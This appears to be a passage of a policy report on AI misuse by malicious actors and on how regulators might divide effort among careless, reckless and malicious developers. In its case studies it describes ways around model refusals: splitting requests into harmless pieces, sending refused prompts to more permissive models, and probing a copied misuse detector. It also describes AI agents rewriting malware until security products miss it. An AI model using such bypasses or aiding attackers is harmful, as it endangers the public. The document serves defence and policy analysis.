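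Some people would welcome AI replacing humanity and do not regard this as harm. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, for example, has argued that people should prepare for such a succession and not fear it. Holding this view does not make anyone malicious, and a handover that people freely agreed to would be very different from a massacre. But a developer who built an AI to displace people against their will would be malicious in this report's sense, whatever they called the result. Such a developer would be hard to spot, because they could be a respected engineer with no history of violence.

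### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so would harm them badly. The motives he lists for mass destruction include ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusions and curiosity. An extortionist wants something and may back down when threatened, so there are probably fewer people whom nothing can deter than the list suggests.

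Even a tiny share of people who want to cause harm is dangerous if enough people have the means. Suppose that one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one, and that people decide independently. If *N* people have such a weapon, the chance that at least one of them uses it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*.

| People with the means, *N* | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|
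| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | More than 99.99% |

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but the table shows what denial of capability is for. It leaves people's motives alone and reduces *N*.

The alternative is to reduce the share of people who want to attack. Ćirković, an astronomer who has written a reply to Bostrom, proposes doing this through deradicalisation. With a million people able to attack, halving the share from one in a million to one in two million would lower the chance of an attack from 63% to 39%, as much as halving the number of people able to attack (*N*). But it is hard to find the people to work with. Groups that recruit openly are easier to find, but a lone person with a private grudge may never come to anyone's attention.

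How much harm each attack does also matters. Bostrom compares two weapons that a semi-skilled team of five could make in a year. If it is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and so would civilisation. If it is a disease that can kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Denial therefore has to be much stricter for biological weapons than for bombs, because a single failure could be enough to destroy civilisation.

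### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known group to have combined apocalyptic aims with serious resources. It had thousands of members, some of them trained scientists, and a lot of money. According to Bostrom, it tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

Most of Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to develop and use weapons failed. It never got a nuclear weapon. It released biological agents several times in the early 1990s without killing anyone, so far as investigators could tell, and in one case the bacteria came from a harmless strain. Its nerve agent attacks killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway the following year. But the agent used on the subway was impure and the method of releasing it was crude, so the death toll was far lower than it might have been.

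The cult's case also shows the risk of relying on threats. Its leaders attacked the subway partly to disrupt a police raid they were expecting, so the prospect of arrest seems to have brought the attack forward.

AI could have helped the cult with some of these problems. A good model can explain why an experiment failed, and might have noticed a mistake that the cult's own scientists missed. Anthropic describes a similar case involving conventional weapons, in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude models to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Within hours of a rocket test that apparently failed, the group's members were asking Claude what had gone wrong.

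A chatbot could not have supplied the cult with materials or done the laboratory work, and secret testing would still have been risky. A recent plot suggests that these obstacles remain. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) describes a doctor in India who allegedly tried to make the poison ricin in his flat for a group linked to Islamic State. The plan was to poison water supplies, temple food and crowded markets. He used search engines and at least one AI chatbot to research chemicals and suppliers, but he had not managed to isolate the poison when police stopped the plot in November 2025. Alexe also cites an Indian research institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties.

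This is reassuring about today's chatbots, though less so about the future. The doctor failed despite his medical training, but he was using a publicly available chatbot in 2025. A much better model could do more of the planning and troubleshooting, and robots may eventually do some of the laboratory work.

### Users rather than builders

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing clusters, which terrorists and most criminals cannot build or rent unnoticed. According to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, terrorist organisations will probably rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source tools, and the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". In almost all the cases recorded so far, people used models that somebody else had built.

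The exceptions to watch for are powerful states, which can train their own models, and people inside frontier developers. An employee or founder who wanted to cause a catastrophe would already have access to the most capable systems, so measures aimed at outsiders would not stop them.

**Cyberattacks.** In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and left 80 to 90% of the tactical work to the AI. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

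Ten months later, in September 2026, the company reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted this way of working. The report covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. A group with apparent links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software, and rewrote the software until the products couldn't detect it. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

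Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous attackers now differ from the rest in how well they direct AI agents, rather than in technical skill.

**Armed groups.** The researcher Antonia Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* (2026) reports that they told her both of the group's main factions had set up AI units, which used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to plan attacks and improve explosives. They said foreign jihadists had trained commanders to get round the models' refusals. One former fighter said the group used to send 200 men into an attack but had learned from AI that 20 could sometimes be enough.

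Juelich did not measure how much difference AI made, and the interviews depend on former members' memories. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* (2026) reports that one faction of the group used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film, so that fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. More worryingly, some former members said that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons.

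**Individuals and small cells.** The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 (ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026)). Indian investigators allege that a member of the cell behind a car bombing that killed 11 people at Delhi's Red Fort had used ChatGPT to research rocket-borne explosives, according to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026). In October 2026, Australian police charged a man who had allegedly used Claude to discuss shooting people at a Sydney childcare centre. Interpol had flagged the chats, according to Singh's *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (2026).

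None of these cases is a catastrophe, and none shows AI giving anyone a weapon of mass destruction. But they are a biased sample, because they come mainly from companies monitoring their own customers and from plots that police uncovered. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with those companies or the police.

### Telling a malicious user from a scientist

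Some malicious users say openly that they want to cause harm, but Anthropic argues that this is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. Careful ones are harder to identify and deny because they ask questions that a legitimate researcher might also ask.

The company's 2026 report includes five biological cases that show how hard this is. In one, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The work could help health officials recognise a dangerous natural strain, or help someone create one. The researcher worked at a credible institution but had hidden their location and used an anonymous e-mail address. In another case, a scientist asked Claude to keep its descriptions of certain toxins vague in progress reports for a national research programme.

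Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Their secrecy has an innocent explanation, since Anthropic doesn't offer its service in their countries and they had to hide their location to use it. They may not have known what their work was for. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, and most believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

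A single conversation is poor evidence of intent. The user's identity, employer and requests over several months are better evidence. Companies can collect some of this, but only if they verify their users' identities and keep records.

### Where to deny capability

A dangerous capability can be kept from a malicious actor at six main points. The last column of the table covers the case where a freely downloadable model has become as capable as the restricted one.

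| Point of denial | What it stops | Does it still work once an equally capable open-weight model exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Thieves who would copy a model and run it without safeguards | No |
| Limiting release to vetted users | Strangers who want to use the most dangerous capabilities | No |
| Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data | Users who rely on the model to know things they don't | Only if the open-weight model's developer filtered its data too |
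| Refusing dangerous requests | Users of a model that runs on its developer's computers | No |
| Controlling chips | Groups that want to train a frontier model or run huge numbers of AI agents | Partly, because a small attack may need few chips |
| Screening DNA orders | People who try to buy genetic material for a dangerous organism | Yes |

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without any of the safeguards on the developer's computers. States are most dangerous when it comes to this kind of theft. RAND considers its highest standard of protection not currently possible, which suggests that a determined state could succeed.

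Banning one account does little if the user can open another. One customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude to draft an entire grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The account belonged to the reseller, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that gave virologists covert access to AI models, but its operator was back within days. ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Vetting therefore has to cover resellers and business customers as well as the people who sign up directly.

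Filtering dangerous material out of training data has an advantage over refusals, because a model can't reveal what it never learned, even if someone removes its safeguards. But a user can still give the model documents containing the missing information, and a capable model may work out some of it anyway. Campbell and colleagues found this in their experiments with chemical data. Filtering also makes a model less useful to scientists, since a model trained on nothing about dangerous viruses can't do much to help design vaccines.

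**Refusals.** Models refuse many dangerous requests but can't be relied on to refuse them all. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacker, but did worse when the hacker divided the work into harmless-looking pieces. According to the German broadcaster DW, the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models in 2026, and 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that four popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, helped undercover US government investigators plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid.

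Refusals can still reduce the help people get. Because of Anthropic's biological safeguards, the bird flu researcher had to use two of its weakest models, which mostly provided clerical help. But the covert platform for virologists easily got around refusals by sending prompts that Claude was likely to refuse to another company's more permissive model. One company's refusals are therefore only as effective as those of the most permissive model that can do the job.

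Controls on chips work best against anyone who wants to train a frontier model, usually a state or a large company. They do little to stop a small group from running an existing model on a handful of machines.

**DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works whichever AI model helped the customer, and even if none did. However, it needs every supplier to take part. It also would not have stopped the ricin plot and would not stop a bombing, since neither requires made-to-order DNA. Bostrom suggests going further and having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that ordinary buyers could not own synthesis machines.

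### How far open-weight models lag

Several points of denial stop working when a comparable open-weight model appears, so it matters a great deal how long open-weight models lag behind the frontier. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities is "at most a few months", but they don't give a measurement to support this. The lag for a particular dangerous skill could also differ from the general one, for instance if the developers of open-weight models filter their training data.

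A well-funded group might have to wait roughly a few months for a new AI capability, since it can rent or buy the computers needed to run a large open-weight model. A person with only a laptop has to wait longer. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), estimates that a capability often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years.

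Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic's enforcement has a similar limit, because it can't disable tools that customers have already built to run without Claude. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service, but the ban didn't affect the finished system, which runs on local models. The Yemeni weapons group had also built simulation tools that work without Claude.

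A company can watch its own service for signs of an attack and alert the police, and the Sydney arrest apparently depended on somebody seeing the chats. If strict refusals drive malicious users to open-weight models they run privately, the police lose that evidence.

### Toner's adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that keeping dangerous AI from spreading can't work for long, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly after the first developer gets there. She does accept that advanced AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe.

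She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, governments would only have to watch large stocks of uranium and a few enrichment plants. Eventually, the soil of any large plot of land would contain enough uranium, so governments would have to watch every landowner, and their controls would be more intrusive and less effective.

Toner proposes treating the period before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For biological threats, her examples include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many related diseases. For cyberattacks, they include helping power companies and other essential services improve their security, and using the best AI models to build defensive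 tools before attackers have models that are equally good.

The value of a delay depends on how it compares with the time needed to build defences. If an open-weight model catches up after 6 months and adequate defences take 36 months, society is exposed for 30 months. If denial adds a year to the lag, the exposure falls by 40%, to 18 months. But if nobody starts work on the defences until the open-weight model appears, the extra year only postpones the same 36 months of exposure.

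Denial is useful even if it only buys time, because the people building defences are short of time. Toner herself supports limited measures to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. She says that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she questions them, also turn out to want a year or two of delay rather than a permanent ban. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents adaptation as a complement to restrictions on capability and urges more attention to adaptation.

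The harder case is when nobody can build an adequate defence in time, as could happen with a new disease. For some weapons, Bostrom argues, there may never be an affordable defence, and the world would stay vulnerable for as long as people know how to make them. Toner admits that very fast progress could produce several new threats at once and leave too little time to adapt to any of them. In that situation, it would be reasonable to accept much stricter controls to gain a few extra months.

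Governments may also waste the time. In April 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan called governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". They blame a US federal system in which restricting a few companies is easier than coordinating agencies, hospitals and schools. They still want to invest in defences, partly because a policy that relies on one barrier fails completely when somebody gets past it.

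### The cost to legitimate users

Most people who ask about dangerous subjects have good reasons. Botulinum toxin, which several countries investigated as a weapon, is now a treatment for migraine. In one of the five biological cases, a researcher used Claude to study animal venoms, with the stated goal of finding new painkillers and antidepressants. Some molecules in the same collection could paralyse people. Anthropic's safeguards mostly let the work through, because the company had designed them to stop novices from making known biological weapons. It concluded that no classifier could both allow the benefits and prevent the harm.

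Anthropic proposes giving the most powerful biological capabilities only to trusted users. That would help scientists at established laboratories, whose employers can vouch for them, but it could shut out students, independent researchers and scientists in countries the company doesn't serve, even if their work is harmless. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science. The problem Anthropic describes is real, but the company also has a commercial interest in a system that makes AI companies the gatekeepers.

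Kapoor and Narayanan compare restrictions on AI with the US government's attempts to control encryption software. Officials feared that encryption would help criminals hide their communications. It probably did, but it also made online banking and shopping possible. A narrower approach is to punish people who knowingly help an attacker. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions online. The law that eventually passed applied only to people who had knowingly aided a crime.

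Surveillance is the most intrusive way to deny people the means to cause harm. Bostrom argues that if a discovery let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials, preventing such attacks would take constant monitoring of everyone in the world. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, warns that surveillance introduced for good reasons could grow into totalitarian control, which he counts as a catastrophe in itself. Vetting the users of a few biological tools and screening DNA orders are much less intrusive. If these measures keep the discovery from spreading, they make mass surveillance harder to justify.

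### Why rules have to reach the suppliers

Information does not discourage malicious actors and can even give them ideas. In a 1999 memo, an al-Qaeda leader wrote that the group had become interested in biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make.

Mass murder is already illegal everywhere, and a separate offence of misusing a chatbot will not deter somebody willing to commit it. Rules are useful against such people mainly because they bind the suppliers these people need: the company that trains the model, the data centre that runs it, the reseller that provides an account and the laboratory that makes the DNA. A law can require these suppliers to secure their models, check their customers and report suspicious orders. The laws on frontier developers cover only the company that trains the model.

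Suppliers are usually easier to influence than the attacker. Anthropic's unauthorised resellers, for example, were selling access and presumably wanted to stay in business. Fines, criminal charges and the loss of their own suppliers can deter them, whereas nothing can deter someone who wants to end the world. These penalties work less well on a supplier in a country that doesn't enforce the rules, so governments need to cooperate even if they are rivals. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, considers whether the United States and China could do this. Neither country has much to gain from a third party getting a weapon that could kill people in both, although each may hesitate to share what it knows about the threat.

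## Dividing effort among the three, and the cost of misjudging an actor

Anyone trying to prevent an AI catastrophe has to divide limited money and staff among informing careless developers, regulating reckless ones and keeping dangerous tools away from malicious groups. The best split depends on how much danger each kind of actor adds and how much of that danger the effort would remove.

### A worked example

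Suppose eight actors could each cause a catastrophe. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Actors | Yearly chance that each causes a catastrophe | Yearly chance that at least one of them does |
|---|---|---|
| Three careless developers | 2% | 5.9% |
| Four reckless developers | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| One malicious group | 1% | 1% |

The malicious group has a 2% chance of getting the capability it needs and a 50% chance of success if it does, so its overall chance of success is 1%. If the eight outcomes are independent, the combined-risk formula gives a 12.3% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year.

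Suppose there is enough effort to halve the risk from one kind of actor. The last column below shows the case where the group's chance of getting the capability has risen from 2% to 20%, perhaps because someone has released a powerful open-weight model.

| Where the effort goes | Combined risk if the group has a 2% chance of getting the capability | Combined risk if it has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
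| Nowhere | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| Careless developers | 9.6% | 17.8% |
| Reckless developers | 9.6% | 17.8% |
| The malicious group | 11.8% | 15.8% |

At first, effort directed at the malicious group reduces risk the least. Halving the risk from that group lowers the total by less than half a percentage point, while halving the risk from either kind of developer lowers it by 2.7 points. But once the group's chance of getting the capability passes about 12%, effort directed at it reduces risk the most. That chance can rise even if the group hasn't changed, so someone dividing effort needs to watch which capabilities are spreading as well as what malicious groups are doing.

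Acting before the capability spreads is also better. Keeping the group's chance at 2% prevents an 8-point rise in the combined risk, whereas halving the group's chance after the rise lowers the combined risk by only about 4.4 points.

The example assumes that halving each kind of risk takes the same effort, which is unlikely. Telling three companies about a flaw might take a few weeks, while getting a law passed to bind four others could take years. It is more useful to compare how many percentage points of risk each million dollars would remove. The answer also changes as the work proceeds. Once the careless developers' risk has been halved, halving it again would bring the total from 9.6% to 8.2%, but halving the reckless developers' risk would bring it to 6.8%. So it makes sense to move on to the reckless developers before the careless ones are completely safe.

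Blame is a poor guide to where effort should go. The reckless and careless developers add the same amount of danger here, though most people would blame the reckless ones more. The order of blame is open to dispute even in criminal law. *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing*, a law review article, questions the assumption that intentional harm should always carry more liability than knowingly risking the same harm.

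### Four mistakes about an actor

A remedy can fail, or do damage, if it is aimed at the wrong kind of actor.

| Mistake | Likely result | How the mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a reckless developer about a danger it already knows | Nothing changes. | The company agrees with the warning and keeps its release date. |
| Threatening a careless developer | It hides incidents. | The company reports fewer incidents, but outsiders find as many as before. |
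| Treating a good-faith sceptic as malicious | It stops cooperating. | The company withdraws from voluntary testing and replies only through lawyers. |
| Trusting a malicious actor with safety tools | It learns how to get round them. | The user asks how the tools detect misuse, or its blocked requests soon start to succeed. |

Teaching a reckless developer wastes effort. In the example, the combined risk stays at 12.3%, when rules could have lowered it to 9.6%. The mistake can last for years, because a company that attends every safety workshop looks cooperative. John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of business regulation, warns in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that companies will exploit a regulator who relies entirely on persuasion when they are motivated by profit.

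He also warns against relying mostly on punishment, because it destroys the goodwill of managers who want to behave responsibly and teaches an industry to look for loopholes, which the government then tries to close with more and more specific rules. Braithwaite and Makkai found some evidence for this in Australian nursing homes, which complied better with care standards after inspections in which their managers felt trusted by the inspectors. AI companies are very different from nursing homes, but their managers can also decide how much to tell an inspector.

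A regulator can't notice hidden incidents by reading only what companies report. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents in public databases with the filings that companies must make to the US securities regulator. Of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, the companies had reported fewer than 2%. They weren't necessarily hiding the rest, because they have to disclose only what matters to investors. But with so few incidents reported, a regulator needs records from journalists, users and researchers to tell whether a threat has made a company stop reporting incidents.

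Sceptics may still share test results and report accidents, but they are less likely to do so if they are accused of malice. Scholz suggests reserving criminal penalties for flagrant misconduct, since companies are more willing to follow rules they think are legitimate.

The worst of the four mistakes is to trust a malicious actor. Misplaced teaching fails to reduce the risk, but a tool that raised the group's chance of getting the capability from 2% to 20% would add 8 percentage points to the risk. Trusting a malicious actor is also the hardest mistake to notice, because someone planning an attack has good reason to behave well until then. A company can limit the damage by running a misuse detector on its own computers and giving outsiders only the result, because an attacker with a copy of the detector can test requests against it in private until one gets through.

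### When the type is unclear

If nobody can tell whether a developer is careless or reckless, trying a warning first usually adds little risk. Suppose the developer has a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the right remedy would halve it. If the developer turns out to be reckless, each month spent on a useless warning raises the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points, which adds up to a full point over a year. So the regulator needs to set a deadline and name the change it expects to see by then.

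*Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* (Braithwaite, 2005) proposes a system of this kind for regulators in general, called a pyramid. The regulator starts by talking to the company. If that fails, it tries increasingly severe penalties, and if those fail, it takes away the company's ability to do the dangerous work, for instance by revoking its licence. A company that improves moves back down. The regulator doesn't need to know the company's type at the start, because it can learn this from how the company responds.

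The top of the pyramid is for incompetent companies as well as defiant ones. Braithwaite thinks incompetence may be the most common reason why talking and penalties both fail. His example is the manager of a nuclear power plant who wants to obey the rules but lacks the engineering knowledge to do so. A developer like this doesn't fit neatly among the careless, reckless and malicious, because it knows about the danger and wants to avoid it but can't. If nobody yet knows how to control a very powerful AI system, every company trying to build one is in that position, and warnings and fines won't provide a way to control it.

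The middle steps matter too, because a regulator that can only shut a company down will rarely use that power, and companies know it. Braithwaite gives the example of taking a television station off the air. An AI regulator whose only power was to block a model might find it just as hard to act over a missing test report, so it would also need warning letters and fines.

The size of fines may matter less than whether the regulator notices violations. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai) draws on interviews with 410 chief executives of small organisations that ran nursing homes. It found partial support for the idea that a higher likelihood of detection improves compliance, but none for the idea that likelier or more severe punishment does. The range of available punishments was narrow, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a $2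 billion fine. But it suggests that a regulator with a small budget should hire inspectors before it asks for larger fines.

The pyramid's main weakness for AI is that it relies on the regulator having another chance. A regulator can learn from a company's response to a late report or a failed test, but a catastrophe may leave nobody to learn from it. Braithwaite would normally start with talking even after a serious breach at a nuclear plant, though he allows exceptions for compelling reasons. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model seems to justify an exception, because nobody can take them back. For steps like that, it would be safer to start at the top of the pyramid and require permission in advance.

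### How the types mix

So far the example has treated the eight actors as separate, but a careless developer can also help a malicious group by leaking its model. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one of the careless developers leaks its model during the year, and that a leak raises the group's chance of getting the capability from 2% to 20%. The group's overall chance is then 7.4%, and the combined risk is 14.7%. Preventing leaks would bring the combined risk back to 12.3%, which is nearly as large a reduction as halving the danger of the careless developers' own accidents. It would also prevent the help that a leaked model would give the group in later years. Teaching careless developers to secure their models is therefore partly a way to keep the capability from malicious groups.

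A reckless developer can have the same effect if it cuts its security budget to keep up with a competitor. It may accept the risk of an accident in its own laboratory without thinking much about who else could use the model.

Warnings also move developers from one type to another. Suppose someone warns all three careless developers, and two of them halve their risk while the third carries on without a good reason. The combined risk falls to 10.5%. The third developer is as dangerous as before, but it is now reckless, so another warning would probably achieve little. It needs the same rules as the four that were reckless from the start. If those rules halved the risk from all five, the total would fall to 6.8%.

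A warning that fails is still useful because it leaves a dated record that the company knew. It works best when it goes to someone who can stop the work. Otherwise the company may repeat what happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when one team had seen signs of trouble but the people handling a later outage had not heard about them.

A single company can contain all three types. Its security team might not know that the test environment has a flaw, its chief executive might know that monitoring is poor and want to release the model anyway, and one of its engineers might plan to sell the weights to a hostile government. A briefing would help the security team, a penalty might influence the chief executive, and only restricted access would stop the engineer. Treating the whole company as one type would leave two of these problems unaddressed.

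Even one executive can be inconsistent. Braithwaite describes companies as "bundles of contradictory commitments", run by people who want both to make a profit and to obey the law. They may put either aim first, depending on the day and who else is present. A company's record is still useful evidence about its next decision, but people should expect exceptions to both good and bad records.

### Objections to sorting by intent

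Some critics think asking what developers know and want is the wrong place to start. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that most of the danger is "structural", like climate change. In his view, neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes people who release AI systems irresponsibly because they gain from it and no regulation stops them.

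Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that the distinction between wanted and unwanted outcomes is still useful. He said many people who first hear about AI killing everyone assume that somebody must have told it to, and he wants a short way to say that he means cases where nobody did. He agreed that some cases are neither accidents nor misuse, such as two countries at war that each use powerful AI to win, where the fighting kills everyone. Krueger answered that such cases show how unclear intentions are, because the designers on both sides wanted to win and neither wanted extinction. Byrnes regards them as edge cases.

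The two disagree less than the post's title suggests, since both reject a simple choice between accident and misuse. A separate category for reckless developers addresses much of Krueger's complaint, but the label may not persuade the people it describes. One commenter on the post pointed out that researchers who hear about "recklessness risk" may decide the warning is for someone else because they don't feel reckless at work.

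Rob Bensinger made a different objection in the same discussion. If someone tries to use AI to become a dictator and loses control of it, Bensinger would count the result as an accident, because what the person wanted no longer matters. That is reasonable as a description of the outcome, but the person's aim still matters for prevention, because a better method of controlling AI would prevent an honest developer's mistake but help the would-be dictator succeed.

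Krueger's word "structural" comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. They argue that people who look for accidents and misuse tend to examine only the last step before the harm. In many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

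Their main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. At first, commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

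In the invented example, closing one of the four reckless companies would lower the combined risk from 12.3% to 11.0%. But if its customers and staff move to a new company that is under the same pressure and takes the same risks, the total goes back to 12.3%. This objection is serious for any plan that deals with reckless developers one at a time, but less serious for rules that bind every competitor, because those rules change the pressure.

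*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, argues that "structural" is best understood as a way of looking at any risk, so it makes no sense to say what share of AI risk is structural, as Krueger does when he calls it the large majority. In a later comment, a co-author wrote that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three. The Uber crash involved at least the last two, so someone trying to prevent another could train the engineers and change what the company rewards.

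### Harm with nobody responsible

Sorting by intent is hardest when no particular actor causes the harm, which is the first ending in Critch and Russell's decision tree. Their real-world example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage.

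Critch and Russell also tell a story in which companies cause a disaster though each step is only an attempt to stay in business. Companies adopt AI tools that help managers, and the tools gradually take over the managers' jobs. Firms that insist on keeping people in charge can't match their competitors' prices, so they automate or close. Eventually, automated mining, construction, transport and manufacturing companies trade mainly with one another and need nothing from people. They use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, but by then people depend on them too heavily to shut them down easily.

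If this kind of harm added a separate 3% yearly risk to the invented example, the combined risk would be 14.9%. Making all eight actors perfectly safe would still leave the 3%. Critch and Russell propose new institutions that would monitor how algorithms interact across the whole economy and check whether people can still shut them down or redirect them. They compare this to food safety. A small amount of lead in one meal does no noticeable harm, but lead builds up over many meals, so governments set limits for every producer.

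Some AI agents may also have no owner that anyone can find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that it could sometimes be practical to give such an agent legal personhood, so that a court has something to hold responsible. This might help a victim claim compensation if the agent has money. It is less clear how personhood would deter the agent, which may not respond to a fine as a company does.

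Existing disclosure rules do little to reveal diffuse harms. Allmendinger and colleagues found that company filings had covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as damage to news media or democratic processes. The researchers explain the gap by arguing that a failed system costs its owner money, whereas no single victim of a society-wide harm can hold a company to account.

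Intent is still useful as one question among several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has categories for misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warns that the three overlap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats intent as one of seven features of a risk. Another is whether the harm comes from one agent or from the interaction of many.

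Sorting risks by intent can also help people divide the work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case, or structured argument, about an AI agent that writes code for a company called RobotCorp. The safety case separates harms that involve human malice from those that don't, then splits the second group into scheming by the AI and ordinary mistakes, allowing each of these two a probability of less than 1 in 40,000. This makes it clear that someone has to examine each branch. The project covers only scheming and leaves mistakes to another safety case, so the total is reliable only if someone writes that other case.

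### Measures that need no diagnosis

Some measures work without anyone having to decide what a developer knew or wanted. The clearest example is a licence that would require every company to pass safety and security tests before training or releasing a frontier model. A careless developer would discover the danger while preparing for the tests, and a reckless one could no longer skip them to get ahead. A malicious group wouldn't apply, but it would find it harder to steal a model from a company that had met the security standard.

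Scholz gives a reason to require approval before a product goes on sale. Companies usually learn how profitable a new product could be long before anyone learns what harm it might do, and no single company gains much from paying for research that benefits everyone. To address this, US drug regulation requires companies to investigate a drug's dangers before they can sell it.

Under strict duties, a regulator can punish a breach without proving what the developer knew, so it also doesn't have to work out which kind of developer broke the rule. Strict duties cost less to run than a licensing system because the regulator doesn't have to examine every model in advance. But a reckless company can still decide that breaking the rule is worth the penalty, and a careless one may not know that the rule applies to it. A licence is safer for any step that nobody can undo, while strict duties suit frequent,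 smaller obligations better, such as reporting incidents.

A measure applied to every developer may suit none of them perfectly. Suppose a licence cuts every developer's risk by 40%, while a remedy chosen for the developer's type cuts it by 50% if the diagnosis is right and does nothing if it is wrong. In the invented example, licensing all seven developers lowers the combined risk to 7.9%, while tailored remedies lower it to 6.8% if all seven diagnoses are right. Tailored remedies are still slightly better with one wrong diagnosis, but the licence is better with two. Expecting only two mistakes in seven seems optimistic, given how hard it was to establish what people at OpenAI knew, even after two published company accounts and an outside investigation.

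Safeguards built into a model have a similar advantage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so better security or filtering for it can reduce many risks at once, as long as users can't remove the safeguards.

General rules also go out of date. Braithwaite argues that regulators have to rely more on persuasion in industries where technology changes faster than the rules can. A licence that listed particular tests might be obsolete within a year. One that required the developer to argue that its model was safe, and let the regulator reject the argument, would last longer, but the regulator would need expert staff to judge each case.

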